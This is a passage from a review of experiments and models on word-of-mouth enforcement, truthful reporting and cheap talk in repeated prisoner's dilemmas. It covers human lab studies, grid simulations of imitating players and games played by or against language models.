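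*Word-of-Mouth Communication and Community Enforcement* (Ahn and Suominen, 2001) is an earlier paper with the same structure. It studies sellers who can save money by delivering low quality and buyers who can only decide whether to buy. The 1999 working paper of the same title pairs equal numbers of sellers and buyers at random in every period. Some other buyers, called spectators, watch each trade and can tell the buyer beforehand whether they know anything bad about the seller. Buyers refuse to deal with a seller they know has cheated but go on trading with everyone else. Spectators have no reason to lie, since what they tell others doesn't affect their own trades.

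Word of mouth is efficient in large markets. A cheat's next customer can draw on the memories of many spectators, so the number of spectators needed per trade grows only with the square root of the number of buyers. A market with four times as many buyers needs about twice as many spectators per trade.

But buyers also need a reason to listen. If keeping up contacts costs something and every seller always delivers high quality, no buyer will pay to hear about sellers, and then sellers can cheat unnoticed. This is why Ahn and Suominen found that in a large market every equilibrium includes some low quality. In the equilibrium they describe, sellers choose their quality at random in their first period and, if they choose high quality, stick to it. The more contacts cost, the more bad sellers there must be for buyers to find contacts worth keeping. Beyond a certain cost, there would be so many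 bad sellers that no buyer would risk dealing with a stranger, and trade would collapse.

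## Experiments and simulations of talk between neighbours

In the theory, players are patient, and they pass on what they see and punish when their strategies require it. Experimenters have tested parts of this with people, simulated players and language models. Laboratory experiments usually replace the discount factor with a chance that the game continues. If a game has an 80% chance of continuing after each round, a player who wants to maximise expected earnings has the same incentives as one with $\delta=0.8$.

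### Talking after bad news

The simplest test uses a single link. In *Negotiating Cooperation under Uncertainty*, Dvorak and Fehrler (2018) had 458 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas in pairs, with a continuation probability of 0.8. Each person played seven games, with a new partner each time. After every round, players received a signal of their partner's action that was wrong 10% of the time.

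The game had three versions. In the first, players also saw the actual moves. In the second, they saw both signals but not their partner's move. In the third, each player saw only the signal about their partner's move, so nobody knew how their own move had looked to their partner. In each version, some pairs couldn't talk, some could chat for two minutes before the first round, and some could also chat for 40 seconds before every later round.

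| | Moves visible | Both signals visible | Only the signal about the partner visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperation in round 1, last three games** | | | |
| No chat | 38% | 28% | 43% |
| One chat at the start | 98% | 92% | 96% |
| Chat before every round | 100% | 97% | 98% |
| **Fall in cooperation by round 11, all games** | | | |
| One chat at the start | 10 points | 31 points | 35 points |
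| Chat before every round | None | 8 points | Under 1 point |

One chat at the start raised average cooperation over all rounds and games by 53 percentage points when moves were visible, and by 39 and 44 points in the other two versions. Without chat, how well the players could observe each other made no difference to cooperation.

One conversation may not have been enough under noise because most pairs hadn't discussed what to do after a bad signal. In the chat logs, somebody in almost every pair proposed that both cooperate, but fewer than one player in ten threatened to punish a defection or suggested a more complicated plan. Two players who always cooperate have only a 35% chance of getting through five rounds without a bad signal, so most pairs soon faced one.

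Pairs who could keep talking rarely threatened each other at that point either. They compared signals and payoffs, complained, sometimes accused each other of cheating, and mostly went on cooperating. In the third version, players who had cooperated and then received a bad signal cooperated again 43% of the time without chat, 59% after one chat and 73% with chat before every round.

The evidence that continued talk matters more under noise comes mainly from this decline over the rounds. Averaged over all seven games, the extra benefit of repeated chat did not differ significantly between the three versions, though it did in the last game. Dvorak and Fehrler (2024) conclude that one conversation is enough when players see each other's moves, and that repeated communication is important when they don't. The continuation probability never changed, so the experiment doesn't show how much patience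 players need.

### Lies and silence

The third version also tests whether people report private signals honestly, as players do in the models of Compte and of Kandori and Matsushima. Dvorak and Fehrler chose payoffs for which an equilibrium with truthful reports exists. In the last three games with repeated chat, players reported a signal in 37% of the later rounds, and 96% of these reports were true. But they mentioned only 45% of the bad signals they received.

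Players lied more often when a lie could be useful. Those who said they had cooperated were telling the truth 93% of the time overall, but only 75% of the time when their partner had received a bad signal about them. The partner could not check such a claim. There was no second witness, and the players couldn't compare reports as Awaya and Krishna's partners do, because the errors in their two signals were independent.

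People may stay silent because reporting takes effort, rather than for strategic reasons. Kamei and Nesterov (2024), in *Endogenous monitoring through voluntary reporting in an infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma game*, tested the effect of a reporting cost with 360 people in groups of eight. In each round, the computer randomly paired the members of a group without telling them whom they were facing, and the game continued with a probability of 95%. Each player earned 25 if both cooperated and 10 if both defected.

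After each round, players could report what their partner had done. Some reports went only to the partner's next opponent, and others to all the partner's later opponents. Reporting was either free or cost one point, a fifteenth of what a player gains per round from mutual cooperation.

| | Reports reach the next opponent only | Reports reach all later opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting is free | Most players report, and cooperation is strong | Most players report, and cooperation is strong |
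| Reporting costs one point | Reports are rare, and cooperation is hardly better than without them | Reports are occasional, but the record builds up and cooperation grows |

In a control treatment without reports, contagion was the only way to punish a cheat, and cooperation collapsed easily. Even a small cost of reporting can undo a scheme that relies on people choosing to report, unless each report reaches many people. Kamei and Nesterov contrast their results with a 2018 experiment by Camera and Casari, in which buyers could pay to report a seller's conduct to the seller's partners over the next six rounds. This option did not raise cooperation, but reporting cost more relative to the gains from trade than in Kamei and Nesterov's experiment.

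Reports in Kamei and Nesterov's experiment were always true, because the computer passed on the actual move. Kamei and Nesterov justify this by citing earlier gossip experiments, such as Fonseca and Peters's from 2018, in which almost all reviews were truthful although people could lie. Ali and Miller predict that victims will hide an offence so that they can cheat their next partner. The design also leaves out this motive for silence, because reports went to the offender's next opponent and the reporter's own next opponent learned nothing from them.

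### When the whole group gets the news

In most of the theory, news of cheating matters because people who were not harmed help punish the cheat. Corten, Rosenkranz and colleagues (2016), in *Reputation Effects in Social Networks Do Not Promote Cooperation*, tested whether such news raises cooperation, using 156 people in groups of six. In each of 40 rounds, everyone played separate prisoner's dilemmas with two of the other five. Two cooperators earned 40 each and two defectors 20 each, while a lone defector earned 60 and the other player nothing. In some groups, people saw only the results of their own games, while in others they saw the results of every game in the group.

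The experiment follows a model by Raub and Weesie. They calculated that if everyone hears about any cheating, the threat to stop cooperating with a known cheat sustains cooperation when $\delta$ is above 1/2. If players know only their own results, $\delta$ must be above 5/7, because a cheat can exploit partners it has not yet met. Corten and colleagues therefore expected more cooperation in the informed groups, but did not find it.

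The result is weaker evidence against the theory than it seems. Faster news makes cooperation possible only for players whose patience lies between the two thresholds. A game with $\delta=0.975$ lasts 40 rounds on average, so for most of the experiment the threat was probably strong enough to sustain cooperation in both conditions. Always defecting was also an equilibrium in both, and the theory doesn't predict which equilibrium people will choose. The groups were also complete networks, so news reached everyone directly and no player could block it. The computer delivered the news, so nobody could lie or keep quiet.

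Corten and colleagues review earlier work with mixed results. Rapoport and colleagues ran a similar experiment and found more cooperation when players saw the others' results, but didn't test whether the difference was significant. Buskens and colleagues studied trust between players on networks, and found that people learned from past behaviour but reacted much less to the prospect that others would hear what they did. If that holds more widely, news helps people avoid cheats but does little to deter cheating.

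Corten and colleagues also cite experiments in which players can change partners. Rand and colleagues found that cooperation rose when subjects could change partners often, but not on fixed or slowly changing networks. Ahn and colleagues found that reputation helped when subjects chose their partners and could exchange information voluntarily at a cost. Leaving a cheat punishes them without harming innocent neighbours, so it avoids the difficulty that kept the centre of the star from punishing one player on the rim. The folk theorems for fixed networks do not include this punishment, because players in those networks cannot leave a partner.

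In *Cooperation Survives and Cheating Pays in a Dynamic Network Structure*, Antonioni, Sánchez and Tomassini (2016) report an experiment on a changing network in which participants could pay to make their past behaviour look more cooperative to others. The overall level of cooperation hardly changed. These participants exaggerated their own records, whereas the reporting protocols deal with go-betweens who lie about somebody else.

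### Simulated players who copy their neighbours

In evolutionary models, players copy neighbours who earn more instead of working out whether cheating would lead to punishment. *Network reciprocity turns cheap talk into a force for cooperation* (Song, Shen and Han, 2025) simulates 40,000 players on a square grid whose edges wrap around, so that everyone has four neighbours. Before playing with a neighbour, a player either signals that it will cooperate or stays silent, and the signal costs nothing. Two cooperators earn 1 each and two defectors earn 0, while a defector paired with a cooperator earns $1+r$ and the cooperator earns $-r$.

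There are four kinds of player:

- *Plain cooperators* always signal and always cooperate.
- *Conditional cooperators* signal, and cooperate only with neighbours who also signal.
- *Silent defectors* never signal and always defect.
- *Liars* signal and then defect.

Conditional cooperators and liars pay a cost $\gamma$ in every game for the effort of thinking. With $r=0.2$ and $\gamma=0.2$, the player named in each row earns:

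| | Against a plain cooperator | Against a conditional cooperator | Against a silent defector | Against a liar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cooperator | 1 | 1 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Conditional cooperator | 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Silent defector | 1.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Liar | 1 | 1 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

At each step, a randomly chosen player compares its total payoff with that of a random neighbour. It copies the neighbour with probability

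$$\frac{1}{1+e^{\,10(\phi_{\text{own}}-\phi_{\text{neighbour}})}},$$

where $\phi$ is the payoff. If the neighbour earned 0.4 more, the player copies it about 98% of the time, and if it earned 0.4 less, about 2% of the time. Once in 100,000 updates on average, a player instead picks a strategy at random. Each simulation gives every player 30,000 chances to update on average, and Song and colleagues report averages over the last 3,000.

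Talk helps because the strategies displace each other in a cycle. Silent defectors exploit plain cooperators but earn nothing from conditional cooperators, who earn 0.8 from each other. A group of conditional cooperators can therefore expand into an area of silent defectors. Plain cooperators then displace the conditional ones because they avoid the payoff deduction for thinking. This happens at different times in different parts of the grid, so cooperation never dies out.

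Whether liars ruin this depends on the cost of thinking. At $r=0.2$, the outcomes on the grid are:

| Cost of thinking $\gamma$ | Who survives |
|---|---|
| 0 | Liars dominate |
| Small, up to about 0.14 | Conditional cooperators, silent defectors and liars |
| About 0.14 to 0.16 | All four |
| About 0.16 to 0.26 | Everyone except liars |
| About 0.27 and above | Silent defectors dominate |

Talk between neighbours fails to sustain cooperation if thinking doesn't lower a player's payoff, because lying doesn't lower it either. It also fails if thinking lowers payoffs so much that nobody listens before deciding. Talk fails too when anyone can meet and copy anyone else, unless payoffs influence players so little that they copy almost at random. Without such random copying, liars take over if thinking doesn't lower payoffs, and silent defectors take over if it does.

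Song and colleagues' model includes liars and purely local interaction, but its players do not weigh future payoffs. They remember nothing about past rounds, so they can only send promises about their next move and cannot report offences. It is also doubtful that people update their strategies as the model assumes. *Rethinking network reciprocity over social ties* (2018) reviews experiments in which subjects responded to how much their neighbours had cooperated, and did not copy better-paid neighbours even when they could see their payoffs. This behaviour is closer to the conditional strategies of repeated games.

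*Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* (Sun, Su and Wang, 2025) keeps imitation but lets players remember past rounds, though they cannot talk. On a network where cooperation in a one-off game spreads only if its benefit is more than 10 times its cost, the threshold falls to 3.4 times the cost if players meet indefinitely, never make mistakes and respond to the partner's last move by a fixed rule. Any chance of error raises it back to 10. By contrast, Dvorak and Fehrler's pairs kept cooperating with 10% errors when they could talk about the errors.

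*Clustering Drives Cooperation on Reputation Networks, All Else Fixed* (2022) models repeated prisoner's dilemmas between pairs, with gossip about past behaviour. It links cooperation to clustering, as Ali and Miller's results on triangles do for partners who reason. The paper measures how often players must meet before cooperators earn more than cheats. A single cooperator among cheats never catches up with their earnings, so the model explains how cooperation lasts but not how it begins.

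### Language models as players

In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) used Dvorak and Fehrler's design, with the same payoffs and continuation probability (0.8), but had people play against OpenAI's language model GPT-5.2. Players saw each other's moves without error. The 234 participants cooperated in 49% of rounds without chat, 84% when they could chat with the model once before each game, and 85% when they could chat before every round. Participants who chatted with another person before every round cooperated about 8 percentage points less than those who chatted with the model, but this gap was no longer distinguishable from zero in the last three games.

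One conversation was probably enough because people had little to discuss with the model. It cooperated in the first round of at least nine games out of ten and rarely defected first. When cooperation broke down, the human had almost always caused it.

The experiment also gives evidence on whether punishments are credible. Participants almost always kept their promises to cooperate, but when their partner defected, they carried out only about half of their threats. The most common strategy against another person was tit-for-tat, which repeats the partner's last move, while the most common against the model was unconditional cooperation. The estimates can't clearly separate these two strategies, however, because so few games included a defection.

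*When Numbers Start Talking* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of agents run by GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, played a prisoner's dilemma and three other games for ten rounds. Each agent was instructed to be either cooperative or selfish and was not told its partner's type. There were 20 runs for each combination of types and means of communication. In some runs the agents could write to each other in English, in others they could send only ten numbers per round, and in others they could send nothing. In further runs the numbers carried no message, because the agents produced them without being asked to communicate or a computer generated them at random.

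Pairs of cooperative agents always cooperated. Pairs with at least one selfish agent generally cooperated less in the last of the ten rounds than similar pairs did in a one-off game. Buscemi and colleagues conclude that repetition often discourages cooperation, but this comparison is a poor test of the theory of repeated games. The agents knew which round was the last, and cooperating in the last round of a prisoner's dilemma can't bring a player any later benefit. The experiment doesn't show how the agents would behave if the end were uncertain or if they were more or less patient.

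In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, English produced more cooperation than numbers did in pairs with a selfish agent. The numbers were not random, since 0 and 1 made up 74% of the decimal numbers agents sent, but their meaning was unclear. Across the four games, round-by-round cooperation under decimal messages had a correlation of 0.49 with cooperation under English, compared with 0.44 when agents sent nothing, so the numbers brought agents' play only slightly closer to that of agents who could talk. As in Anwar and Georgalos's experiment, each player had contact only with their partner, so neither experiment tests whether a language model would honestly pass on news about somebody else.
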